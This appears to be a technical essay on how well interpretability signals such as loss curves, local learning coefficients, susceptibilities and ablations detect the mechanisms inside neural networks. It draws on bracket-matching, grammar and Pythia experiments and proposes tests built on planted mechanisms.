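Wang and Murfet used the same task to test whether the shape of the loss around a network distinguishes the two rules. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the free energy formula implies that the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC by odds of roughly

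n^Δλ

where n is the number of samples and Δλ is the difference between the LLCs. With 200,000 samples and a difference of 1, the odds are 200,000 to 1. Wang and Murfet reasoned that if they changed the training data in a way that raised one rule's LLC, fewer networks would learn that rule.

To find the sequences that would do this, they took 30 of Li's networks and measured the susceptibility of each whole network's excess loss to 1,024 training sequences. They then compared the three networks that had rejected the most omitted sequences (about 91 per cent each) with the three that had rejected the fewest (0, 0.1 and 11.1 per cent). The larger a sequence's susceptibility in the nesting networks relative to the counting networks, the more giving it extra weight should raise nesting's LLC relative to counting's.

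The sequences with the largest gap in this direction are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Wang and Murfet called them "almost nested". At the other extreme, they picked out "almost equal" sequences, in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and the running total is mostly below zero. Some correctly nested sequences were about as extreme, but they could not see what those had in common.

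Two invented examples, (())())) and )))()((), suggest why these sequences matter. Both have three opening and five closing brackets, so they should be about equally easy for a network that counts brackets. But the running total is negative only at the last two positions in the first sequence, while it is negative at all eight in the second. A network that checks for negative totals therefore has much less evidence that the first is unbalanced.

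Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each type, used them to replace some of the incorrect sequences in the training data, and trained 100 new networks on each version. They also estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the altered data.

| Training data | Average share of omitted sequences rejected | Effect on the LLCs of existing networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% | (baseline) |
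| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% | fell for both, but more for nesting |

All 100 networks learned to count when the training data had more "almost nested" sequences. Adding more "almost equal" sequences led more networks to learn nesting, and the networks rejected 49.7 per cent of the test sequences on average. A network can reject any share of these sequences, so the average doesn't show how many networks learned nesting. Wang and Murfet think this effect was weaker because "almost equal" sequences were already common. In 100,000 random sequences, they found about 3,700 "almost equal" ones and only about 500 "almost nested" ones.

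These results are good evidence that susceptibilities measured on training sequences alone can identify data that favours one algorithm over another. The two changes moved the outcome in opposite directions, so adding duplicated data cannot alone explain the effect. The LLC explanation is less secure, because Wang and Murfet expected "almost equal" sequences to raise the LLC of counting, but these sequences lowered the LLCs of both rules. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction.

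The original runs also split much more evenly between algorithms than the posterior odds would suggest if the LLCs differed by as little as 1. Wang and Murfet treat it as a hypothesis that ordinary training matches the posterior.

In principle, we can detect differences from the geometry that we cannot detect from the loss, as in the earlier example of w₁²w₂⁴. It is less clear that the bracket networks are such a case, because networks with equal accuracy can have different losses. One network might give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and another only 0.6. If the nesting networks already had higher losses on "almost nested" sequences, we could have identified these sequences from the per-sequence losses, without any sampling. Comparing the losses of the same six networks on the same 1,024 sequences would settle this with very little computation.

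The analysis also depended on knowing in advance how the networks differed, because Wang and Murfet chose the six networks by their results on the omitted sequences. Without those results, they would have had 30 sets of susceptibilities and no reason to compare those six. A fairer test of a task-agnostic method would be to cluster the 30 networks by their susceptibilities first, then check whether the clusters match the two rules.

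### Low-loss paths between mechanisms

Earlier work looked at the loss between two trained networks instead of around each one. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended on the image's class. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while networks trained on the ordinary images relied on the picture. The researchers confirmed this by moving the boxes or swapping the pictures and checking which networks lost accuracy.

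Lubana and colleagues connected the two kinds of network by a simple curved path through weight space along which performance on images with boxes stayed good. So in principle, a network could switch mechanisms without a noticeable change in the training loss. Performance got much worse partway along the straight line between the networks. They conjectured that two networks separated by such a drop always rely on different features of the input, and proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

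The conjecture allows for symmetries, such as swapping two neurons along with their weights. The earlier toy model with the loss (ab − 1)² shows why it must. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but halfway between them the product ab is about 3 and the loss is about 4.1.

Two networks can rely on different features even when there is no barrier between them. In the example at the start of this section, the networks at (1, 0) and (0, 1) do so, yet every point on the straight line between them has zero training loss. A barrier is useful evidence because finding one takes only training data and a few loss measurements, but it can show only that two networks differ, not how they differ.

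The same study found that retraining on clean data may leave a mechanism in place. In one experiment, 60 per cent of the original training images had boxes. After further training at a low learning rate on 2,500 images without boxes, the network still chose the class indicated by the box 90.1 per cent of the time when the picture showed something else. Additional training that deliberately created a barrier between the old and new weights reduced this to 8.75 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

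### Ambiguous rules in language

Examples of English questions can also fit more than one rule. A model can turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, because they are the same "does". In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the model has to move the main auxiliary to form a correct question. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers on questions where both rules work and tested them on questions where only the main-auxiliary rule does. They trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each mix of data.

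Training loss and accuracy on familiar questions were stable and nearly the same for every seed. On the test questions, some runs swung back and forth between the rules during training. The runs that settled ended with either 0 or 100 per cent accuracy. It was therefore impossible to tell from the aggregate training loss which rule a network had learned or whether it kept switching between them.

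The mix of training data strongly affected which rule the networks learned. Besides forming questions, the training could include copying statements, some of which had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above. None of the 50 runs learned the main-verb rule without such statements, but most runs learned it when nearly all the statements had such a clause. Data from one task can therefore determine which algorithm a network uses for another.

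The competing rules in the bracket and question tasks belong to separate networks, but Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen looked for competing solutions within one network in *The Heuristic Core* (2024). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then removed half of its attention heads and MLP layers in 12 different ways. On ordinary examples, the accuracy of all 12 reduced networks stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model's. But on sentence pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the second doesn't follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 per cent.

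Nine heads appeared in all of the reduced networks, so these networks were not separate solutions. Several of these heads attended to words that appeared in both sentences, which is a useful but unreliable clue. The full model still needed some of them for the harder cases. Removing one head lowered accuracy on ordinary examples from 83.3 to 82.9 per cent. On pairs that swap subject and object, like "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", it lowered accuracy from 86.7 to 45.4 per cent. A researcher who tested only ordinary examples would have thought this head almost irrelevant.

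### Mechanisms for rare or absent inputs

Researchers found all of these differences by testing inputs that were absent from the training data or are rare in ordinary test sets. A task-agnostic search usually has no such inputs. If no probe token depends on a mechanism, the tables of losses and susceptibilities contain no information about it, and no clustering algorithm can recover it. A random sample can also miss rare inputs. If a mechanism matters for one token in a million, a random sample of 780,000 tokens, the number Gordon and colleagues clustered, has a 46 per cent chance of containing no example.

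Some of the bracket networks may have had a mechanism that affects only inputs absent from the training data. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 accepted an omitted sequence if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would get only about 75 per cent of the training-like sequences right, so the networks must have used something else for those. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule came from a circuit that was useful early in training but that the networks later learned to suppress on familiar sequences. Other one-layer networks often seemed to behave this way for part of their training, which supports this idea, but the researchers did not isolate the circuit.

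Early loss curves could have revealed this rule. A network that made the best predictions it could from the first bracket alone would have a loss of 0 on sequences that start with a closing bracket, 0.41 on correct sequences, and 1.10 on incorrect sequences that start with an opening bracket. The loss curves would split into these three groups, but they would not show whether the circuit for this rule survived after the network learned a better one.

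Ablation on familiar data can also miss such dependence. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention of every head, accuracy on training-like sequences fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, while behaviour on the omitted sequences often changed a lot. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The researchers suggest that backup circuits, the kind of redundancy discussed in the previous section, may compensate on familiar inputs but fail on others.

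A defender of susceptibilities can reply that the missing rows are a fault of the probe data, not of the method. Wang and Murfet's definition applies to any token in any context, including one that never occurs in the training data. If the sampled weights were saved, a row can be added without new sampling, by measuring the new token's loss at each saved draw.

But someone still has to know which token to try. This would have been easy in the bracket task, because about 12 per cent of all sequences of 40 brackets are of the omitted kind, so a random sample would soon have included some. A mechanism in a language model might respond only to one particular series of five tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ such series.

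If a component affects only inputs that are absent from the training data, moving its weights never changes its excess loss, because researchers measure that loss on the training data. Its susceptibility to every token is then exactly zero, even to the token that activates it, as it is for a part whose output no later weights use. Reweighting the training tokens cannot reveal the component either, so the component is an extreme case of the null space described earlier.

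The example with two features has a similar problem. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the loss is 0 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1), but each path's susceptibility to this input is the same at both settings. A researcher who has already found such an input may therefore learn more from its loss than from its susceptibilities. For a component that the network never uses on the training data, it would also help to measure how much the loss on that input varies when only the component's weights change.

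Researchers could look for such inputs without knowing the mechanism by generating many unusual inputs and keeping those on which networks from several training runs disagree. In the bracket task, if some runs had learned each rule, this would quickly turn up sequences like ))((. It would not have worked for the 100 networks trained on more "almost nested" sequences, because all of them had learned to count.

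## What can be claimed about finding mechanisms of every kind

Many of the misses described so far happen because of what a signal measures, so less noise or a better clustering algorithm would not prevent them. How much this matters depends on what researchers claim the methods can do.

### What the researchers claim

Baker and colleagues describe the main application of susceptibilities as "discovering internal structure in neural networks". In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues write that the analysis can "uncover novel mechanisms". Elliott and Murfet call susceptibilities a "systematic and computable tool" for reading a trained model's internal structure, and Gordon and colleagues suggest that their version may be "a useful complement to existing interpretability methods". A method can satisfy all of these claims by finding some structure, even if it misses most of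 what a network does.

Gordon and colleagues call their results "the spectrum of Pythia-14M". Physical spectra can leave out some of a material's vibrations, so the word doesn't imply a complete list, though it may sound like one. For example, when both oxygen atoms of a carbon dioxide molecule move outwards and inwards together, the molecule absorbs no infrared light, so chemists have to observe this vibration in another way.

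Baker and colleagues also define internal structure as "the linear algebraic structure" of the table of responses. On this definition the analysis can't miss any structure, because whatever leaves no pattern in the table doesn't count as structure. Physicists often define structure by a system's responses, and it is a reasonable place to start. But this definition doesn't establish whether the table reflects every part of the network that does an identifiable job.

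### What the searches found

In the 3-million-weight transformer, the second principal component of the susceptibilities picked out the induction circuit in all four training runs. In the main run, the circuit includes three of the eight heads in the first layer and two of the eight in the second. A random choice of three heads from the first layer and two from the second would match these five with probability 1 in 1,568, so chance is a poor explanation.

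Baker and colleagues consider the third component less clearly related to a known mechanism than the second. Five heads had positive loadings on it, and earlier ablations had linked three of them to predicting closing brackets. A fourth specialises in verbs with particles and in patterns such as the "://" of a web address followed later by "/", which the researchers suggest are a kind of bracketing.

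Both results recover mechanisms that researchers already knew about, so they are most useful as a check that the method can find something real. The principal component analysis did not take behaviour as an input, but Baker and colleagues interpreted the components using six token types they had chosen beforehand, including induction patterns. A component reflecting something outside those six types would have been harder to recognise.

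The "spacing fin", a group of spacing tokens in Wang and colleagues' map of the tokens, was new and suggested that the model counts spaces. The map's overall layout was similar in all four training runs. However, the fin is a group of tokens, and to establish a counting mechanism, a researcher would have to identify the heads that count and show that disturbing them disrupts the count.

Gordon and colleagues' 510 clusters from Pythia-14M are the broadest result. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token, such as the asterisk for multiplication and for italics. Others group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their members.

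The clusters contain 976 tokens on average, so together they cover at most about 498,000 of the 780,000 tokens, or 64 per cent. Many of the rest probably lie in what Gordon and colleagues call the main body, a dense region with no clear boundaries. When their algorithm starts from a token there, the best cluster it can find includes nearly every token it has reached, so it discards them all and starts again elsewhere. A mechanism with a moderate effect on a wide range of tokens could lie entirely within the main body.

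Larger models also produced fewer clusters. The algorithm found 358 in the 31-million-weight Pythia model and 249 in the one with 1.4 billion weights. The largest model is very unlikely to have about 30% fewer mechanisms than the smallest. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the count falls because sampling is harder in larger models, distances between tokens are noisier, and each token excites more patterns. The number of clusters is therefore a poor estimate of the number of mechanisms.

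### What the autoencoder comparison measures

No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used three from the middle layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features each. For every cluster, they took up to 30 tokens and looked for a feature that was unusually active, relative to the surrounding text, on at least 80 per cent of them. They found one for 259 clusters, or 50.8 per cent. Nearly all of these features were unusually active on fewer than 5 per cent of the tokens from other clusters, so the matches are quite specific.

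They measured each feature at the token's own position, after the model had read it. But a language model predicts a token one position earlier, and the susceptibility concerns that prediction. A match therefore shows that both methods group the same tokens in context, not that the feature helps to predict them. Repeating the comparison one position earlier would be an easy test of this.

The match rate is also weak evidence of how many mechanisms either method has missed. Suppose two methods each find 100 mechanisms, 50 of which are the same. The match rate is 50 per cent whether the network has 150 mechanisms or 10,000. Each method has found two thirds of the mechanisms if there are 150, but only 1 per cent if there are 10,000.

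Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate the size of an animal population. If two catches of 100 animals have 50 in common, the estimate is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. This assumes that the catches are independent. Clusters and autoencoder features both tend to reflect common, regular patterns, such as punctuation, code and mathematical notation. They therefore probably overlap more than independent methods would, and the same calculation would underestimate the total.

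A cluster without a match might reflect something the autoencoders missed. It might correspond to a combination of features, none of which is active on 80 per cent of the cluster's tokens, or to something the two models represent differently. Or the algorithm may have cut a group out of a continuous spread of tokens, in which case there may be no separate mechanism to match.

The comparison linked at most 259 of the 98,304 features to a cluster. This is partly because the procedure looked for only one feature per cluster, and neighbouring layers probably contain similar features. But a feature could also lack a cluster because its pattern is too rare, as the algorithm rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. Its tokens could also lie in the main body or be scattered over several clusters. The feature might also describe activity that doesn't affect any prediction, as a quiet feature does before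 the network uses it.

### The assumption underneath

This work depends on the hypothesis, stated by Gordon and colleagues, that the geometry of the loss encodes a network's internal structure and that averages over the posterior give access to it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains that because training produces a single setting of the weights rather than a distribution, researchers associate a "local Bayesian model" with that setting and study the network through it.

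*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) calls the broader view structural Bayesianism. Bayesian inference usually compares models by how well they predict. According to structural Bayesianism, it can also favour one internal structure over another when both predict equally well. If so, the posterior contains information about how an algorithm works as well as about its outputs. The idea developed from *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021), which described programs as singular points of a loss landscape.

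Murfet and Troiani's main evidence concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read a tape one symbol at a time and follow a table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a rule gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Murfet and Troiani let the machine misread entries in this table with small probabilities. These probabilities can vary continuously, like a network's weights, so the machine has a loss landscape with the error-free program at a minimum.

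Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of type i leads to a wrong answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani proved that the curvature involving misreadings i and j is proportional to

E_x[ gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x) ]

This holds for a polynomial that has the same zero-curvature directions as the loss. The average is above zero only if the two misreadings can spoil the answer to some of the same inputs. If a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with its own set of rules, every average that involves one rule from each set is zero, and the two branches appear as separate blocks in the matrix of curvatures.

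One worked example is a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. It moves right past every B and switches to an "accept" state when it meets an A. The machine's table can be misread in 30 ways. When the machine runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, 24 of these misreadings cannot spoil any answer on their own. Two combinations of the other six also have no curvature, which leaves four curved directions. One of these directions corresponds to leaving the accept state while the machine is on an A, which would obviously ruin the program.

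This is good evidence that geometry can reflect the steps of a computation. But many of the 24 directions are flat because the machine doesn't use the corresponding rule on these inputs. For example, it never reaches a blank square in the accept state, so misreading the rule for that case changes no answers. Even with exact mathematics, curvature doesn't reflect every rule in the table.

Redundancy also affects the geometry. If a program corrects any C simultaneous misreadings among d kinds, and only those d probabilities can vary, Murfet and Troiani show that the learning coefficient is at most

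d / (2(C + 1))

More error correction thus lowers the upper limit, but idle parts lower the coefficient too. In the earlier network with output ax + b(x − ax), the exact LLC of the two weights together is 1/2 both at (1, 1), where each path backs up the other, and at (1, 0), where the second path is idle.

### How far it applies to neural networks

Murfet and Troiani stress that the geometry depends on both the program and how it is run. A simulator could recognise part of the program and look up the result instead of executing that part, and the geometry would then not reflect the skipped part's structure. They also point out that most ways of making programs continuous would create no deep relation between geometry and structure. They present the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis.

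Ji and colleagues give an argument for this extension. Changing a component's weights changes its output, and inserting that new output into the original network produces exactly the same predictions as changing the weights. Changing the weights is therefore a kind of intervention on the network's activity. They also prove that, under a regularity condition, a component's LLC is half the number of independent ways in which small changes to its weights can alter the model's responses.

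Gordon and colleagues tested whether the posterior matters by replacing its draws with plain random noise around the trained weights. The clustering algorithm then found 288 clusters instead of 510, and the results no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. This supports using the posterior, but since 288 clusters appeared without it, finding clusters doesn't by itself confirm the hypothesis. The noise baseline also used losses, and differed only in how it chose the weight settings at which to measure them.

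Dmitry Vaintrob raises two objections in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theory's predictions become exact as the amount of data goes to infinity, but with finite data the errors can be very large in a model with many parameters. The theorems also require the singularity to be exact. Suppose the loss along one direction is v⁴ + 0.001v². Very close to v = 0, the second term dominates, so the exact LLC is 1/2. But with nβ = 30 and no pull towards the trained weights, the estimate is about 0.25, the value for v⁴ alone. The estimate approaches 1/2 only when nβ is far above a million.

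A practitioner could reply that 0.25 is the more useful number, because it describes the loss over the distances the draws cover. But they can then no longer rely on theorems about the exact LLC to interpret the estimate, and need experiments instead.

Ji and colleagues' experiments suggest that singular learning theory adds little to ordinary curvature in practice. They measured Pythia-1B within the region where its predictions hardly change, and split each LLC estimate into the part that curvature explains and a remaining correction. At the setting where they report this comparison, the correction was about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. The correction was larger for samplers that left this region, but it followed a trend shared across the model and didn't identify the components that did the task.

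Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) is about why networks generalise and bears on mechanisms only indirectly, but one reply to it mentions an assumption that also matters here. The reply assumes "some relation between the Bayesian posterior and SGD", the procedure that trains the network. Susceptibilities don't depend much on this relation, because draws near a trained network describe its surroundings however it got there. The stronger idea that the LLC predicts which algorithm training will favour does depend on it. Wang and Murfet rely on that idea when they choose training data to change the LLCs of two algorithms.

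### Three senses of coverage

Calling a method task-agnostic can mean three things:

- Nobody named a behaviour before the search.
- The search finds every mechanism that affects the loss on the probe data.
- The search finds every mechanism in the network.

The evidence supports the first claim for the searches by Baker, Wang, Gordon and their colleagues, and for the clustering of loss curves by Kangaslahti and colleagues. Researchers still chose the probe data, the components and the minimum cluster size, and people or language models labelled the results. But the researchers didn't have to know about a pattern beforehand to find it, as the spacing fin shows.

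For per-token losses, the second claim is almost true by definition if "finds" only means that some measurement changes. It fails if a researcher must be able to recognise the mechanism, because clustering merges skills and discards rare ones. For susceptibilities, the claim fails even in the weaker sense. In an earlier example, a weight direction lowered the loss on one token and raised it on another without changing either token's susceptibility.

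The third claim is false for all the signals considered here. A component that matters only on inputs absent from the data doesn't change any of the readings on the data, no matter how many tokens and draws a researcher uses.

The table summarises what each signal can miss. "Proved" means a theorem or a worked example establishes the entry, even if only for a small model. "Measured" means an experiment supports it, and "conjectured" means only an argument supports it.

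| Kind of structure | Aggregate loss | Per-token loss | LLC | Susceptibility | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare or opposing effects | Can miss (measured) | Registers, but mixes skills (measured) | Can miss (conjectured) | Can miss (proved) | Average effect can miss (measured) |
| Features that form before the loss falls | Can miss (proved) | Can miss (proved) | A head's own LLC can miss (proved) | Misses while no later weights read the feature (proved) | Misses while no later weights read the feature (proved) |
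| Changes after the loss levels off | Can miss (measured) | Can miss (proved) | Registers some (measured) | May register some (conjectured) | Registers a known mechanism (measured) |
| Redundant or cancelling parts | Can miss (proved) | Can miss (proved) | Can miss (proved) | Can miss (proved) | One at a time can miss; joint removal registers (measured) |
| Differences only on unprobed inputs | Misses (proved) | Misses (proved) | Can miss (proved) | Can miss (proved) | Can miss on familiar inputs (measured) |

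The worked examples prove that a kind of miss is possible, but they don't show how often it happens in a language model. A defensible claim is that these methods can find mechanisms nobody named in advance, if those mechanisms affect enough of the probe tokens and differ enough from others in how the chosen components respond.

### Testing a search against known mechanisms

To measure how often a search misses something, researchers need a system whose structure they already know. Elliott and Murfet describe a test on the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They built a wall down the middle of a 20 × 20 grid, leaving one gap in it, and measured how the direction of one magnet on the left varied with the total of the magnets' directions on each side.

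At a moderate temperature, the covariance with the magnet's own side was more than 25 times the covariance with the other side, so the wall was easy to detect. Near the critical temperature, where distant magnets begin to act together, the ratio fell towards 1, even though the wall was the same. A sampler's settings affect the draws from a neural network in a similar way, so failing to find a planted mechanism at one setting would not prove that the method can never find it.

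Ji and colleagues ran a comparable test in a real language model, though on a mechanism that training had produced. They first used ablations and other interventions to identify 26 components that Pythia-1B uses to predict closing brackets. When they removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy at around 60 per cent. They then measured the geometry of all 144 heads and MLP layers and compared it with the effects of ablation.

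| What they compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| LLC and ablation effect in the finished model, artificial bracket strings | 0.64 |
| The same on natural text with brackets | 0.16 |
| Changes in a component's total curvature and in its ablation effect | 0.51 |
| Changes in a component's total curvature and in the median ablation effect of all components | 0.50 |
| Changes in the number of constrained directions and in ablation effect, circuit components | 0.09 |
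| The same for all other components | 0.47 |

The first figure shows reasonable agreement, but that agreement nearly disappears on natural text, for which nobody had identified the circuit. The third and fourth figures are almost equal, so a component's curvature follows a trend across the whole model about as well as it follows the component's own role.

The number of constrained directions is more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growth of the circuit's components. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by producing larger effects along directions the data already constrained. A count of directions doesn't measure that kind of growth.

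They also found redundancy among the eight heads of the first layer. Removing all eight together had a much larger effect than the summed effects of removing each one alone. Over training, the heads' total curvature followed the summed single effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03). Curvature therefore missed the redundancy in a model with a billion weights, as the small examples predicted.

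The test is a limited measure of coverage. It used ablation as the reference, so it would not reveal a mechanism that both ablation and geometry missed. It also tested the LLC and related curvature measures, but not clusters of tokens.

Planting mechanisms would avoid the first problem. Compilers can translate a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what every part does. However, the theory behind susceptibilities assumes that a network's weights are near a minimum of the loss, and compiled weights may not be. Training the compiled network further would help, but researchers would then have to check that the mechanism was still there. They could instead plant a behaviour by adding examples of it to the training data.

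In a fair test, one team would plant the mechanisms and another would search for them without knowing what they were. The hard cases should include a rule that applies to one token in 20,000, a rule whose trigger never occurs in the probe data, and a head with a backup. The first team can add redundancy to any network by copying a head and halving the output of both copies. This leaves every prediction unchanged, so any difference in the results comes from the redundancy alone.

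The network should also contain an idle head whose output no later weights use. A good search would find no mechanism there, but rescaling the head's column of susceptibilities could turn noise into an apparent pattern. Training a second network without the planted examples would help identify other false alarms, because both networks will learn mechanisms that nobody planted.

The number of planted mechanisms limits what a success would prove. If a search found all 20 of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1 per cent would take 299 planted mechanisms with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to mechanisms like the planted ones.

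When nobody knows the full list of a network's mechanisms, comparisons with other methods can help. Autoencoders and crosscoders read a network's activity, so they can represent a feature before it affects the loss. Weight-decomposition methods split the weights into simpler parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few for any input. If such a method finds a part that corresponds to no cluster, researchers can remove it and measure the loss on every probe token. A clear change on some tokens would mean the clustering missed a mechanism that matters on the probe data. If the loss didn't change, they could remove the part together with suspected backups and test other inputs before concluding that it was idle.
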